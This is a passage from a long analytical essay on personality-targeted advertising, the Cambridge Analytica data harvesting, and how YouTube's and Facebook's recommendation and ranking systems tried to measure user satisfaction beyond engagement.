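The other campaigns gave weaker support. In one, people low in openness installed a crossword app more than twice as often after seeing the matched ad (0.96% against 0.41%). People high in openness installed it slightly less often after seeing their matched ad, but that difference could be due to chance. The remaining campaign showed a puzzle game's introverted audience either the game's usual ad or a soothing one written for introverts. The install rate was 0.37% with the soothing ad and 0.32% with the usual one. The campaign had no extraverted audience for comparison, so the soothing ad may have done better partly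 because it was more appealing to people in general, although Matz and colleagues offer further evidence that this was not the whole explanation.

Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson raised a more basic objection in a 2018 letter to the journal. Facebook's software predicts which people in an advertiser's chosen audience will respond to an ad and favors them, so the people who see it are not a random sample of that audience. Two ads aimed at the same group of introverts can therefore reach different people within it, perhaps younger ones for one ad and keener shoppers for the other. A difference in sales may then come from who saw each ad rather than what it said.

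In *Reply to Eckles et al*, Matz and colleagues agreed that this could threaten field studies in general, but thought it highly unlikely to explain their results. They have a point about the beauty campaign, where each ad sold better to the audience it was written for. A better ad or a keener audience could not produce that pattern on its own. But Facebook's software could if it picked different sorts of people for each combination of ad and audience, and only random assignment would rule that out.

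The problem has continued since the dispute. Braun and Schwartz (2025), whose work *A/B Testing Caution* summarizes, found that the platforms' own tools for comparing ads also show each ad to a different mix of people. This can distort the size of an ad's apparent advantage or even make the wrong ad look better. BBC Science Focus' *Facebook is still experimenting on you in really strange ways, research claims* reports the same criticism of Google's tests. Wernerfelt and colleagues avoided this problem by withholding ads at random, but they had Meta's cooperation.

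### How Cambridge Analytica got its data

Aleksandr Kogan, an academic at Cambridge University, built a Facebook app called thisisyourdigitallife that included a personality quiz. The app resembled research by Kosinski, who never worked for Cambridge Analytica, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business. People who installed the app let it read their Facebook data. Facebook's rules at the time also let it read their friends' data, unless those friends had blocked this in their privacy settings. About 300,000 people used the app, and Facebook later estimated that it had collected data on up to 87 million, which would mean that nearly all of them were never asked.

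In October 2020, the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data-protection law, sent Parliament its final account of the events that followed. Facebook announced in April 2014 that it would restrict apps' access to friends' data, but gave existing apps a grace period. In May, Kogan asked for extended access for research. Facebook refused because the request would break its terms, but left the app running. In June, Kogan's company signed a contract to supply data to SCL Elections, the British firm behind the Cambridge Analytica brand.

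Kogan used the quiz answers and Likes to model the personalities of the app's users and their friends. Kogan's company and SCL then matched these people by name, date of birth and location to records SCL already held, including voter files and consumer data from commercial brokers. The combined data covered about 30 million registered American voters. An entry might include a voter's name and address, a predicted personality, and scores for how often the person voted and for which party.

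The ICO concluded in 2018 that Facebook broke the law by failing to safeguard people's information and by not being open about how others harvested it. Facebook eventually paid a £500,000 fine. The case strongly supports Zuboff on consent, because Facebook treated a privacy setting that most people had probably never noticed as their permission.

### What the regulator found

The ICO's investigation covered 42 laptops and computers, 31 servers and 700 terabytes of data. Cambridge Analytica had advertised more than 5,000 data points on each of 230 million American adults, which the ICO thought was probably an exaggeration. The largest commercial file it listed had 3,000 data points on 100 million people, and another had about 500 on 160 million. The Facebook data had 570 Likes for each of 30 million people.

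Cambridge Analytica's data scientists used ordinary methods. They mostly downloaded free, widely used software and tried different models until they found the one that predicted best. The ICO saw no sign of proprietary technology. The models had some success in predicting the traits of people whose data the company had used to build them, but the ICO judged that their accuracy on new people was "likely much lower". A model can partly memorize its training data, which is why Kosinski and colleagues tested theirs on people whose data they had held back. Some of the company's staff doubted the predictions and worried about what their bosses were saying in public.

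The ICO suspected that some of the data had been used in the 2016 US presidential election, but it could not determine whether any particular part of a campaign had used Kogan's data. It also concluded that the data could not have been used in the Brexit campaign, because the data Kogan passed on was about American voters. In *Brexit Spin Masters Jump on Unconvincing Cambridge Analytica Conclusions*, Lucas (2020), a former member of Parliament, objects to people treating the ICO's letter as a clearance. He writes that the ICO had confirmed the use of unlawfully obtained Facebook data to support Donald Trump's election. The letter is more cautious about that, but he is right that it describes serious misuse of data.

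None of this measures how many votes the firm changed, because nobody withheld its ads from a random group of voters. If matching political ads added votes at the same rate that matching beauty ads added sales, a campaign that reached 10 million people would gain about 530 votes from the matching. That would make no difference in most elections, though George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000. Votes may be much harder to win than cosmetics sales, or easier, since changing a vote costs no money.

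Later studies suggest that matching ads to personality has some effect. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024), people read iPhone ads that an AI had written for different personalities. For each standard deviation increase in extraversion, people offered about $33 more for the phone in the ad aimed at extraverts. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (2024), people in Britain rated how persuasive they found political ads. The researchers defend such ratings by citing an average correlation of 0.41 with attitudes or intentions, but people may often find an ad persuasive without changing their vote.

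A 2025 study, *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, tested whether disclosure protects people from targeted ads. The researchers took real political ads that had run on Facebook in Britain and placed a pop-up warning of possible microtargeting before the personality-matched ones. The matched ads kept a persuasive advantage despite the warning, so people apparently can't just discount an appeal that suits them once they know why they are seeing it. Disclosure may still be worth having for other reasons.

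### Doctorow's and Morozov's objections

The writer Cory Doctorow, in *How to Destroy Surveillance Capitalism* (2020), argues that Zuboff takes ad companies at their word when they tell customers they can change people's minds, and is horrified. Doctorow thinks much of what looks like persuasion is finding people who already wanted the thing or already held the view. He sees monopoly as the deeper problem. A company that controls what most people see when they search can influence them greatly without any insight into their personalities. A company with no serious rivals can also treat its users badly and lobby against privacy laws.

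The Cambridge Analytica evidence fits the first half of this argument very well. The firm's claim to have 5,000 data points was a sales pitch, and its critics repeated it as an accusation. But Doctorow's skepticism can go too far, because the ads in Wernerfelt and colleagues' experiment did win extra customers, so the industry is exaggerating a real effect.

Zuboff had given her answer on monopoly a year earlier, in *'The goal is to automate us'*, an interview with the *Observer* columnist Naughton (2019). She said there may be good reasons to break up the biggest firms, but doing so would leave smaller companies carrying on the same business, with room for more of them. The example of the boot sellers, who each had to buy data because a rival did, supports her view. But users with alternatives could choose a service that tracked them less, which they can't do under a monopoly. By the time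 of *Surveillance Capitalism or Democracy* (2022), Zuboff was herself describing the largest technology companies as an oligopoly, so the two positions are closer than the books' titles suggest.

Evgeny Morozov, a critic of the technology industry, objects to Zuboff's account on different grounds. In *Capitalism's New Clothes*, a 2019 review in *The Baffler*, he argues that she mistakes ordinary capitalism for a new kind. In his view, companies collect data because it is profitable, and they have always done what was profitable. He argues that the logic of surveillance capitalism adds nothing to this explanation, and that invoking it makes companies that earn their money in other ways look better than they should.

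Zuboff would reply that the relationship with the public has changed, since the people who supply the data are no longer the customers. That isn't entirely new either, because commercial television sold its audience to advertisers for decades, though broadcasters could not keep a file on each viewer. Her own example of the Nest thermostat also supports Morozov's argument. People pay for the Nest, and she says it still gathers data about them for other companies. If she is right, charging users does not by itself remove the reason to track them.

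### Inference without persuasion

Neither critic does much to weaken the claim about consent, which does not depend on whether targeted ads work. Kosinski and colleagues mention a large American retailer that used shopping records to predict which customers were pregnant and sent them offers. The coupons could reveal a pregnancy to a woman's family even if she never used them, or start a rumor if the prediction was wrong.

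Errors that hardly matter to an advertiser can be disastrous for the person being profiled. In the example of 10,000 men, the looser cutoff flagged 1,914 straight men as gay, along with 344 gay men. In a country that persecutes gay men, an official with that list could put all of them in danger, even if they had liked nothing more revealing than a pop singer.

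## YouTube: from clicks to watch time to satisfaction surveys

Like the tracking pixels in the boot example, YouTube's viewing records don't show whether people were glad afterwards. Engineers at YouTube, which Google owns, have tried to estimate this from clicks, then viewing time, then survey answers. Each new measure corrected a fault in the one before, but YouTube kept using the old ones too.

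### Clicks

YouTube first recommended videos by overall popularity, so someone who mostly watched cooking videos got the same sports and music recommendations as everyone else. In 2011 it launched a machine-learning system designed to maximize the number of videos people viewed. In a 2021 post, Cristos Goodrow, YouTube's vice president of engineering, explained the reasoning behind counting clicks: "you wouldn't click on something you don't want to watch."

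Views went up a lot, but when the team looked at individual sessions, some of those with more views seemed to be the worst for the viewer. Goodrow gave an example in an interview with Tandon of *Businessworld*. A man searched for a boxing match and clicked on a video whose thumbnail suggested it was the fight, but it only showed someone talking about it. He gave up within a minute, and clicked on four videos in all before he found the fight. The system counted five views, but would have counted only one if the fight had come first.

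A click reflects only what the viewer expected from the title and thumbnail. Creators could therefore gain views by giving videos misleading thumbnails, and the system promoted those videos.

### Watch time

In March 2012, YouTube announced in *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* that the time people spent watching would count for more than clicks. It compared its old method to recommending a TV show because many people had briefly flipped to it while channel surfing.

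Views fell by almost 20% in a day, which the company had expected. Goodrow told Tandon that viewing time then had its second-largest increase ever, and that most videos with misleading titles and thumbnails began to disappear. The increase is weak evidence that viewers were happier, because the system was built to raise viewing time. The decline in misleading titles and thumbnails is better evidence, since very few people want to be misled.

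A few months later, YouTube wrote, "If viewers are watching more YouTube, it signals to us that they're happier." It noted in the same post that longer viewing meant more revenue for creators. YouTube sells the ads that generate this revenue, so it had a reason to like watch time as a measure even if the link to happiness was weak.

YouTube also credited each video for what people watched after it, which favored videos that led to long sessions. Creators were quick to adapt, some by making videos shorter so that more people would finish them and others by making them longer to collect more minutes. YouTube warned that neither approach was likely to work.

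### How the 2016 system ranked videos

Google engineers Covington, Adams and Sargin described the system of that period in *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (2016). YouTube had far too many videos to score every one for every visitor, so it split the work into two stages. The first stage, candidate generation, used a neural network to pick a few hundred videos out of millions based on a person's viewing and search history. The second stage, ranking, used another network and more detailed information to estimate how long the person would watch each candidate if YouTube displayed it, counting a video they didn't click as zero watch time.

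An example with invented numbers shows why this works against misleading titles.

| | Misleading title | Accurate title |
|---|---|---|
| Times displayed | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Clicks | 100 | 50 |
| Average time watched after a click | 30 seconds | 4 minutes |
| Average time watched per display | 3 seconds | 12 seconds |

A system that ranks by clicks puts the misleading video first, and one that ranks by expected watch time puts it second.

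The engineers produced this estimate with a standard click-prediction model, weighting each click by the time watched. The model then learns odds roughly equal to the total time watched divided by the number of displays without a click. For the accurate title, that is 12,000 seconds / 950, or 12.6 seconds, close to the true average of 12. The approximation is good because most displays produce no click.

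Expected watch time is the probability of a click multiplied by the average time watched after a click. The formula is nearly the same as the one for an ad bid, with minutes in place of dollars, and neither accounts for whether the person is glad afterwards.

### Valued watch time

Goodrow's example of the remaining problem is himself. He has stayed up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language on YouTube or improving his cooking. The log of such a night looks like a great success. (The next section covers a theory of why viewing time can mislead in this way, and a harsher complaint about compulsive use reached a jury in 2026, as a later section describes.)

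YouTube's remedy was to survey some viewers about a video they had watched and have them rate it from one to five stars. If the rating is very low or very high, YouTube also asks why. It counts only the time spent on videos that the viewer rates four or five stars as "valued watchtime".

Most people never rate most of the videos they watch, so YouTube uses the survey responses it receives to train a model that predicts how other viewers would have answered. YouTube checks the model's accuracy by comparing its predictions with real responses left out of the training.

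*Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias*, a 2020 paper by Google researchers Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues, describes a system of this kind in more detail, on an unnamed large commercial platform. Its model predicts how a person would rate a video, using inputs that include the person's recent activity and favorite topics, the video's subject, age and popularity, the device and the time of day. The ranking system combines this predicted rating with predictions of engagement to decide what to display.

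For nearly every view, the system still infers satisfaction from behavior, using the surveys to learn what a given pattern of behavior usually means. In the midnight news example, asking a few hundred readers would have shown which team of designers was right on average. That is a real advance, but the system can still misjudge individuals. If 70% of people who watch random videos at one in the morning regret it, the model will predict regret for the other 30% too, unless something else in their records sets them apart.

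Survey answers add information that viewing records lack. *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction* (Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) analyzed more than two million rated views, again on an unnamed platform. People who gave higher ratings had typically watched more of the item, but people who had watched the same share of an item often rated it very differently. The researchers then added predicted ratings to the goal of a program that proposes candidates in a two-stage system. In a live test, satisfying experiences became more common and unsatisfying ones less common. Likes also rose and dislikes fell, although neither was part of the program's goal.

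But survey answers are very scarce. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*, report that the Chinese video app Kuaishou attaches a questionnaire to about 0.5% of views and that users click on fewer than 2% of those questionnaires. That is less than one answer for every 10,000 views. They built a separate pathway in the ranking model to keep data from the unanswered views from overwhelming the answers. The company did not have to choose between satisfaction and watch time, at least in a week-long test in two parts of the app. "Dissatisfied" answers fell by 0.7% and 1.1%, and watch time rose by about half a percent in both.

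One of Li and colleagues' checks on the questionnaire's validity is less convincing. They pointed out that people who answered "satisfied" also watched and liked the video more than usual, but they had introduced the questionnaire because such behavior is an unreliable guide to satisfaction.

The method has also spread to AI-written search answers. *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (2026) describes a system that uses records of what people did and the scores they gave to predict satisfaction with these answers.

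### Who answers the surveys

In the 2020 study, about 2% of people answered the survey, and those who were happier with a video were more likely to answer. Suppose a company surveys 10,000 people, and 6,000 of them liked the video while 4,000 did not. If 3% of the first group and 1% of the second reply, the company gets 180 good ratings and 40 bad ones. It would conclude that 82% of viewers were satisfied, when the true figure is 60%. Sending more surveys would not correct the error, because satisfied viewers would still reply at a higher rate.

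Christakopoulou and colleagues tried to correct for uneven survey response rates by training the model to predict who will reply as well as what they will say. Answers from people who seldom reply then count for more. If phone users reply a third as often as laptop users, each phone user's answer gets three times the weight. In a live test, the correction reduced unsatisfying experiences, especially for people who rarely answer surveys.

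The correction works only to the extent that the system can tell unhappy viewers from happy ones using data other than their survey answers. If the 6,000 happy viewers and the 4,000 unhappy ones look alike in that data, the model assigns them all the same 2.2% chance of replying, every answer gets the same weight, and the estimate stays at 82%.

The timing of the question also matters. Kuaishou's questionnaire appears only after someone has watched for seven seconds or reached the halfway point, so it misses most people who leave at once. It measures people's experience in the moment, which they might enjoy late at night but regret the next morning.

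### What YouTube says about its system now

A YouTube fact sheet groups its measures of a video's performance under "appeal", "engagement" and "satisfaction", which correspond closely to clicks, viewing time, and surveys and likes. In an interview summarized in Search Engine Journal's *How YouTube's Recommendation System Works In 2025* (2025), Todd Beaupré, YouTube's senior director of growth and discovery, similarly said that the company looks at how viewers "feel about the time they're spending" as well as what they do. The system also learns from the time of day and the device, since someone may want news in the morning and comedy at night. It used to rely more on memorizing which viewers had watched a video, but large language models now help it recognize what the video is like.

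Outsiders can't tell how much weight YouTube gives the survey predictions relative to other signals. Goodrow doesn't give the weights, and says they differ from person to person. For example, if someone shares everything, including videos they rate one star, the system gives their shares little weight.

YouTube also sometimes overrides its viewers' stated satisfaction. Goodrow writes that someone may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat, but that YouTube still does not want to recommend it. When YouTube demoted sensational, tabloid-style videos, total watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months, which suggests that the system's earlier recommendations had not maximized watch time.

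### Whether the feedback buttons work

Viewers can also tell YouTube what they don't want without waiting for a survey. Ricks and McCrosky (2022), in *Does This Button Work?*, tested the controls for doing this for Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser. They gave 22,722 volunteers a browser extension that put a "Stop Recommending" button on each video. When someone pressed it, the extension sent YouTube one of four kinds of feedback, chosen at random, or in some cases nothing. The researchers then measured how often YouTube recommended similar videos.

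Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023) used simulated viewers in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*. Each automated account watched 40 videos on one topic, such as antitheism or right-wing politics, then used one method up to 40 times to try to remove that topic from its recommendations.

| Control | Unwanted recommendations prevented (Mozilla) | Fall in the topic's share of the homepage (Liu and colleagues) |
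|---|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% | 49% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% | 77% |
| Dislike a video already watched | 12% | 45% |
| Not interested | 11% | 88% |

The "not interested" button ranked first among the methods tested in the simulated study and last in Mozilla's. The simulated viewers pressed it repeatedly on a single topic and watched nothing more on that topic. Mozilla's volunteers pressed it on whatever annoyed them and otherwise used YouTube as usual, so they may have kept watching similar videos. Apparently, the button can clear a topic from the homepage if viewers press it repeatedly and avoid the topic, but ordinary use does little. The exact ranking in the simulated study is uncertain because only five accounts tried each method on each topic.

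*The ‘You’ in YouTube matters very little when it comes to video* reports that YouTube rejected Mozilla's findings, saying the method ignored how the controls work. The objection has some merit, because YouTube then described "not interested" as meaning that a video or channel is not what the person wanted "at that time", which is narrower than a request never to see anything like it. But many people who press the button evidently do mean that they never want to see anything like it. One of Mozilla's participants rejected a video about a grandmother who ate raw cookie dough, and was still getting medical horror stories of the same type three months later.

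None of the methods had a significant effect on the recommendations beside a playing video. Liu and colleagues think these recommendations depend mostly on the video being played, so a person who keeps watching a topic will keep getting more of it, whatever they have told YouTube.

Many people never tell YouTube which videos they don't want. In a survey by the same team, 44% of American adults who use YouTube did not know the "not interested" button existed. Mozilla's volunteers were more than twice as likely to reject a video when the button was clearly visible on it, so YouTube could collect much more of this feedback by moving the button out of a menu.

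## A model of why more engagement can mean less satisfaction

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, built a mathematical model of how people can end up watching more than they want to, as Goodrow did on those late nights. The company in the model only wants its users to be happy, but it can still make them worse off because it sees only what they do. The harm in the model therefore doesn't depend on the company's incentive to earn money from attention.

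In the paper's example, a guest at a party eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest is hoping someone will move it out of reach. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would have been fine, but the empty bowl would have looked the same.

### How the model works

The model divides a user into two selves. The considered self thinks ahead and decides whether to visit the platform. The impulsive self reacts only to the item on the screen. If an item appeals to the impulsive self, the user goes on to the next one. Otherwise, the considered self can decide to leave.

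Four numbers describe a visit:

- v is the average value of an item to the considered self, as long as it still wants more.
- W is what the considered self would have gained by doing something else in that time.
- q is the chance, after each item, that the considered self still wants more.
- p is the chance that an item appeals to impulse and carries the user on to the next.

Once the considered self has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it, so a visit has two phases. In the first, the considered self still wants more. Each item has a 1 − q chance of being enough, so this phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, just as it takes six rolls of a die on average to get a six. Each item brings v and uses up time worth W, so the average total gain in this phase is (v − W)/(1 − q).

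In the second phase, the considered self would rather go, but it has to wait for an item that doesn't appeal to impulse. The chance of at least one extra item is p, the chance of at least two is p², and so on. The expected number of extra items is therefore p + p² + p³ + …, which equals p/(1 − p). Each one costs W and gives nothing back. Adding the two phases gives:

expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

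expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

These formulas apply to a user who chooses to visit. If the expected utility would be negative, the considered self stays away, and both figures are zero.

### Two ways to reach six items

Suppose that W is 1 and v is 1.5, and that a company tests two changes to its recommendations.

| | q | p | Items per visit | Utility per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
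| Before any change | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Items with more impulse pull | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Items that hold the considered self's interest longer | 0.833 | 0 | 6 | 3 |

Both changes lengthen the average visit from five items to six. One makes users better off, and the other cuts the value they get from a visit by 40%. A company that measures only session length would rate the two changes equally good.

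If the company chooses impulse pull and keeps increasing it, sessions get longer for a while. At p = 0.7, they average 7.3 items, though users gain almost nothing from them. Past p ≈ 0.714, expected utility turns negative and the user quits, so sessions drop from 7.5 items to none. The company could not have predicted this from session lengths. Kleinberg and colleagues think this matches a familiar event, in which someone who announces that they are deleting their account turns out to have been among the heaviest users.

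They prove that when the company can vary only impulse pull, maximizing engagement leaves the user with a utility of exactly zero. As long as users gain anything from a visit, the company can lengthen it by raising that pull a little more. Sessions are therefore longest just before the user would stop visiting, when a visit is worth no more than doing something else. A monopolist that could charge every customer the most they were willing to pay would also leave customers with no net gain, but this company does so while trying to please its users.

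### When engagement is a good guide

Impulse pull is not always bad. Good jokes in a science lecture, for example, may make it both harder to stop watching and more worthwhile. Suppose an item's value rises with its pull, so that v = 1.5 + p. Utility then climbs from 2.5 at p = 0 to about 4.0 at p = 0.55, where visits average 6.2 items. Up to that point, a company that pursues engagement also helps its users. But engagement keeps rising until p reaches about 0.87, where visits average 11.9 items and utility has fallen to zero.

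Engagement can also be misleading when impulse plays no part. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a user watching a long series of instructional videos when one short video would have been enough. If v is 1.2, q is 0.9 and p is zero, a visit averages ten items and is worth 2. It is twice as long as the original visit in the table but worth slightly less.

One theorem shows that, in the model, the most engaging content can be worse for users than the best available content only if it has more impulse pull, or if it takes longer to satisfy people and is worth less per item. Another theorem shows that maximizing engagement gives users nearly the best result possible if no content has much impulse pull and all of it is about equally valuable.

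### How much use is impulsive

There is decent evidence that impulse matters on real platforms. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), in *Digital addiction*, attribute about a third of social media use to digital addiction. According to the Hamilton Project (2026), their estimates of use caused by self-control problems come from a field experiment with 1,933 participants and a model fitted to the results. The exact share therefore depends partly on the model's assumptions.

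The share of viewing that is impulsive isn't enough to determine whether people would be better off without social media. In the worked example, the user quits when that share reaches a third, or 2.5 of the 7.5 items. If each item were worth 3 instead of 1.5, the same 2.5 extra items would reduce utility from 10 to 7.5, and the user would still benefit a lot. To tell these cases apart, a company would need to know how much people value the items they do want, which it can't observe.

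### Where the model could fail

The user in the model knows how strong the pull is and stays away when a visit isn't worth it, but real people may underestimate the pull. A user who kept visiting at p = 0.8 would see nine items per visit and lose 1.5 each time, which is worse than the zero they would get by staying away. The company would still record its longest sessions yet. The considered self may also not get to decide whether to visit, for example when a friend's message has a video embedded in it.

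Kleinberg and colleagues also assume that past viewing doesn't change what users want later, so their model leaves out habit formation. They acknowledge that habit formation may be a major cause of overuse, and say that full addiction would need a different model.

Some psychologists would object to the idea of two selves. *Before You Scroll Again* (2026) favors an account in which self-control is a single calculation, made in the moment, that weighs the expected reward, the effort and what the person would miss by not doing something else. Long-term goals often lose because they take effort and may bring no reward. The main argument still mostly holds, since a choice made this way is a poor guide to what the person values most. The remedy could change, though, because if effort is the problem, making the language lesson easier to start might help as much as making the random videos less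 tempting.

The most debatable choice in the model is to count only what the considered self wants. The sixth video in the example is a loss because the model gives it no value. If the pleasure of watching it counts, and is worth at least as much as the alternative, then watching it isn't a loss. The considered self can also be mistaken. Someone who feels guilty about comedies may believe they ought to watch documentaries every evening, and be no happier for doing it. Russell defines preferences by which of two whole lives a person would choose, which mostly favors the considered self. But many people would choose a life with some lazy evenings, so a machine that tried to remove every impulsive choice would also get their preferences wrong.

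### What a company could measure instead

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest several ways to tell whether a platform is serving chips or salad. Surveys like YouTube's get too few responses to rank everything by, but they could show whether longer sessions leave people more satisfied. If satisfaction rises with session length and then falls, the content is probably valuable but hard to stop watching. A company could also ask people how long they had meant to stay. In the example, they would say five items, while the log would show six. The company shouldn't aim only to close that gap, because the gap is also zero for people who never visit.

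Suppose half of a platform's users have an alternative worth 1 and the other half have one worth 1.2, with v at 1.5 and q at 0.8. If the company raises p from 0 to 0.6, the second half quit, while the first half stay and see 6.5 items per visit instead of 5. The average session is 30% longer, but total viewing falls by 35%. It therefore also helps to count visitors, because a company that looked only at the people still visiting would think the change had worked.

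The model also implies that a reminder to take a break should have little effect on people who still want to watch, but should help the others stop. A large drop in viewing would therefore suggest that impulse has a strong pull. This is harder to test in practice because the recommender keeps learning during the test. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) studied a campaign that reminded users of a short-video platform to go to sleep, and found that it increased their use. The proposed explanation is that the campaign disrupted the usual feedback loop, which left the algorithm better at matching videos to people. It is unclear whether the users were better off.

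### Offering a choice

A company whose feed shows one item at a time can learn only whether people watch that item. Suppose 80 of 100 new users like comedy best and 20 like chess lectures best, but the chess fans will watch comedy if they see nothing else. If the company offers only comedy, it will record 100 people watching comedy. If it offers both for the first few visits, the chess fans will pick chess, and it can serve both groups from then on. The comedy fans lose a little at the start because some of their options are chess lectures, but this loss matters little to a company that expects people to stay for years.

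The method assumes that the considered self chooses, which becomes less likely as the number of options grows. In an extension of the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, the user scans several previews and immediately takes any that appeals to impulse. If each preview has a 20% chance of doing so, at least one of five will do so 67% of the time. More options also give the considered self something better to choose, so the best number depends on the content. A company that picks the number by maximizing engagement will tend to show too many previews, although the researchers found cases where it would show too few.

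In *Recommendation and Temptation*, Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024) try to estimate each item's lasting value to a person, which they call enrichment, and its immediate appeal, which they call temptation. Both influence what people choose and how they rate it afterwards, but the researchers assume that people give enrichment more weight when rating than when choosing. A film that many people choose and then rate poorly is therefore probably tempting, while a film with few viewers but high ratings is probably enriching.

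Recommending the most enriching items does not solve the problem, as one of the three learned from a DVD subscription. That person first ordered *Lawrence of Arabia*, which runs for nearly four hours, returned it unwatched four months later, and finally saw it on a 15-hour flight. An invented example shows why the alternatives matter. Suppose someone gives enrichment a weight of 0.3 and temptation a weight of 0.7.

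| | Enrichment | Temptation | Pull on the person's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long classic film | 10 | 2 | 4.4 |
| Good comedy | 6 | 7 | 6.7 |
| Scrolling on the phone | 2 | 6 | 4.8 |

If the platform recommends only the classic, the person scrolls instead and gets 2. If it recommends the comedy, the person watches it and gets 6. Recommending both is no better than recommending the comedy alone, because the person would still choose the comedy. On a plane without phone service, the person can't scroll, so the platform should recommend only the classic. If the person ought to be studying for an exam, it may be best to recommend nothing. This method outperformed simpler ones in simulations and on the MovieLens film ratings, but it requires knowing something about what people would do off the platform, and a streaming service has little direct evidence of that.

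### Learning from who comes back

Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues, who worked at Meta, object in *System-2 Recommenders* (2024) that the user in the original model either visits or quits, whereas real people gradually visit more or less often. They propose to use these changes as evidence of why people return. Each visit makes another more likely for a while. They assume that the effect of impulse fades quickly and the effect of real value fades slowly, so the timing of people's returns should show which of the two brought them back.

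In most of their simulations, the impulse effect fades four times as fast as the value effect. If time is measured in days, less than 2% of the impulse effect is left a day after a visit, compared with 37% of the value effect. They prove that, under their assumptions, enough data will separate the two. When they made the two effects fade at the same speed, the method could no longer tell them apart.

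That is a serious weakness, because a habit can last for years. Someone who opens an app every morning without enjoying it would look like a satisfied customer, and Agarwal and colleagues say that they leave out long-term addiction. The method also needs a lot of data. One of their tests used more than a million visits by a single simulated user, so a real company would have to pool data from people who behave alike. The company would also have to use return visits only to estimate value, because, as Agarwal and colleagues warn, if it made return visits the target, it could reach that target by increasing impulse pull.

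*Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives* (Livella, Bolis and colleagues, 2026) splits recommendation between two programs, one rewarded for engagement and the other for discouraging long sessions. In the first version, many simulated users eventually left the platform altogether, which few companies would accept. When both programs learned from every interaction, more users settled into moderate use. Nobody has shown that real people would respond the same way.

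### How long users must resist

Users can also try to retrain the system by ignoring what tempts them. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) works out how patient they have to be. In one example, a person wants calm music while working but is also a fan of a singer whose songs are distracting. The person decides deliberately whether to start listening, but impulse determines how long they continue. The singer's songs keep people listening longer, so an algorithm that maximizes engagement tends to play them.

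Suppose a calm piece is worth 10 to the listener and one of the singer's songs is worth 9. Refusing the song costs 9 now. If the algorithm takes the hint and plays calm music from then on, the listener gains 1 each time, so it takes nine calm pieces to make up the loss. Counting the refused song, the listener has to look more than ten recommendations ahead for resistance to be worthwhile. In general, if r(b) is the value of the better item and r(a) the value of the tempting one, the listener must look further ahead than

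r(b) / (r(b) − r(a))

The closer the two values are, the longer this takes. A listener who doesn't think that far ahead will accept the song every time, and the algorithm will keep playing it. The formula applies when other users' behavior has already tilted the algorithm toward the tempting item. If enough people share the listener's taste, the algorithm is easier to steer.

A button for showing disinterest makes resistance easier, even if pressing it is a slight nuisance. The listener can press it and still play some of the singer's songs, because the algorithm no longer learns only from refusals. If the songs keep people listening twice as long as calm music and the nuisance of pressing the button is set at 0.5, the listener has to look only six recommendations ahead instead of ten. Shirali assumes, however, that users know exactly how much they value each item and that the algorithm interprets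 their behavior correctly. YouTube's "not interested" button had little effect in Mozilla's test, so a real listener may press such a button and still have to resist for just as long.

People may find it easier to decide before the temptation appears. *SwitchTube* (2026) tested an interface that lets people commit in advance to a less tempting version of a service but switch back easily. People were more satisfied in the short term, and their use fit their long-term goals better. A company could also learn from such a tool. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that if more people sign up for voluntary breaks while engagement is rising, the extra engagement is probably making users worse off.

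## Facebook's "meaningful social interactions" formula

In January 2018, Facebook changed its News Feed to favor posts that got people talking to each other over posts that people only watched or read. Its managers worried that people were spending time on things they didn't value, a problem much like the one Kleinberg and colleagues later modeled. YouTube had dealt with this by asking viewers how satisfied they were. Facebook instead counted a different kind of behavior, which it called "meaningful social interactions" (MSI).

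Most of what outsiders know about the formula's effects comes from internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, disclosed in 2021. In Platformer's *The Facebook Papers' missing piece*, a former employee warns that many of these documents are casual posts on an internal message board by people who had no part in the decisions. The point values and experimental results in them are therefore better evidence than the complaints.

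### Two reasons for the change

Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said the change was for users' well-being. He cited research showing that passively consuming media, especially video, was not as good for people as interacting with others, and he said he expected time spent on Facebook to fall. In *Bringing People Closer Together*, Mosseri (2018) explained that Facebook would predict which posts people would want to discuss with their friends, such as a request for advice, and rank those higher, leaving less space for publishers and businesses.

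*Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a *Wall Street Journal* article by Hagey and Horwitz based on the documents, describes a second reason. Likes, comments and reshares had fallen through 2017, and for years people had been writing fewer posts of their own. The company feared that they would eventually leave. Its data scientists never worked out why the numbers had fallen, but they suspected that professional video was part of the problem.

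In an internal training video, an employee said that Facebook had an "ethical duty" not to turn users into zombies, and that "people will probably leave the app if it's bad for them." Protecting users and retaining them are compatible aims as long as the interactions that keep people active on Facebook are also good for them.

### How the points worked

Facebook had little more than a month to choose the weights. According to Metz's CNN report on the internal notes, *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, the company surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which feedback they found meaningful. It also studied experiments that had given people extra likes or comments, and used the results to predict how many more posts those people would write. The weights therefore partly reflected the company's business problem of getting people to post again.

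| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction, such as "love", "haha" or "angry" | 5 |
| Reshare without added text | 5 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

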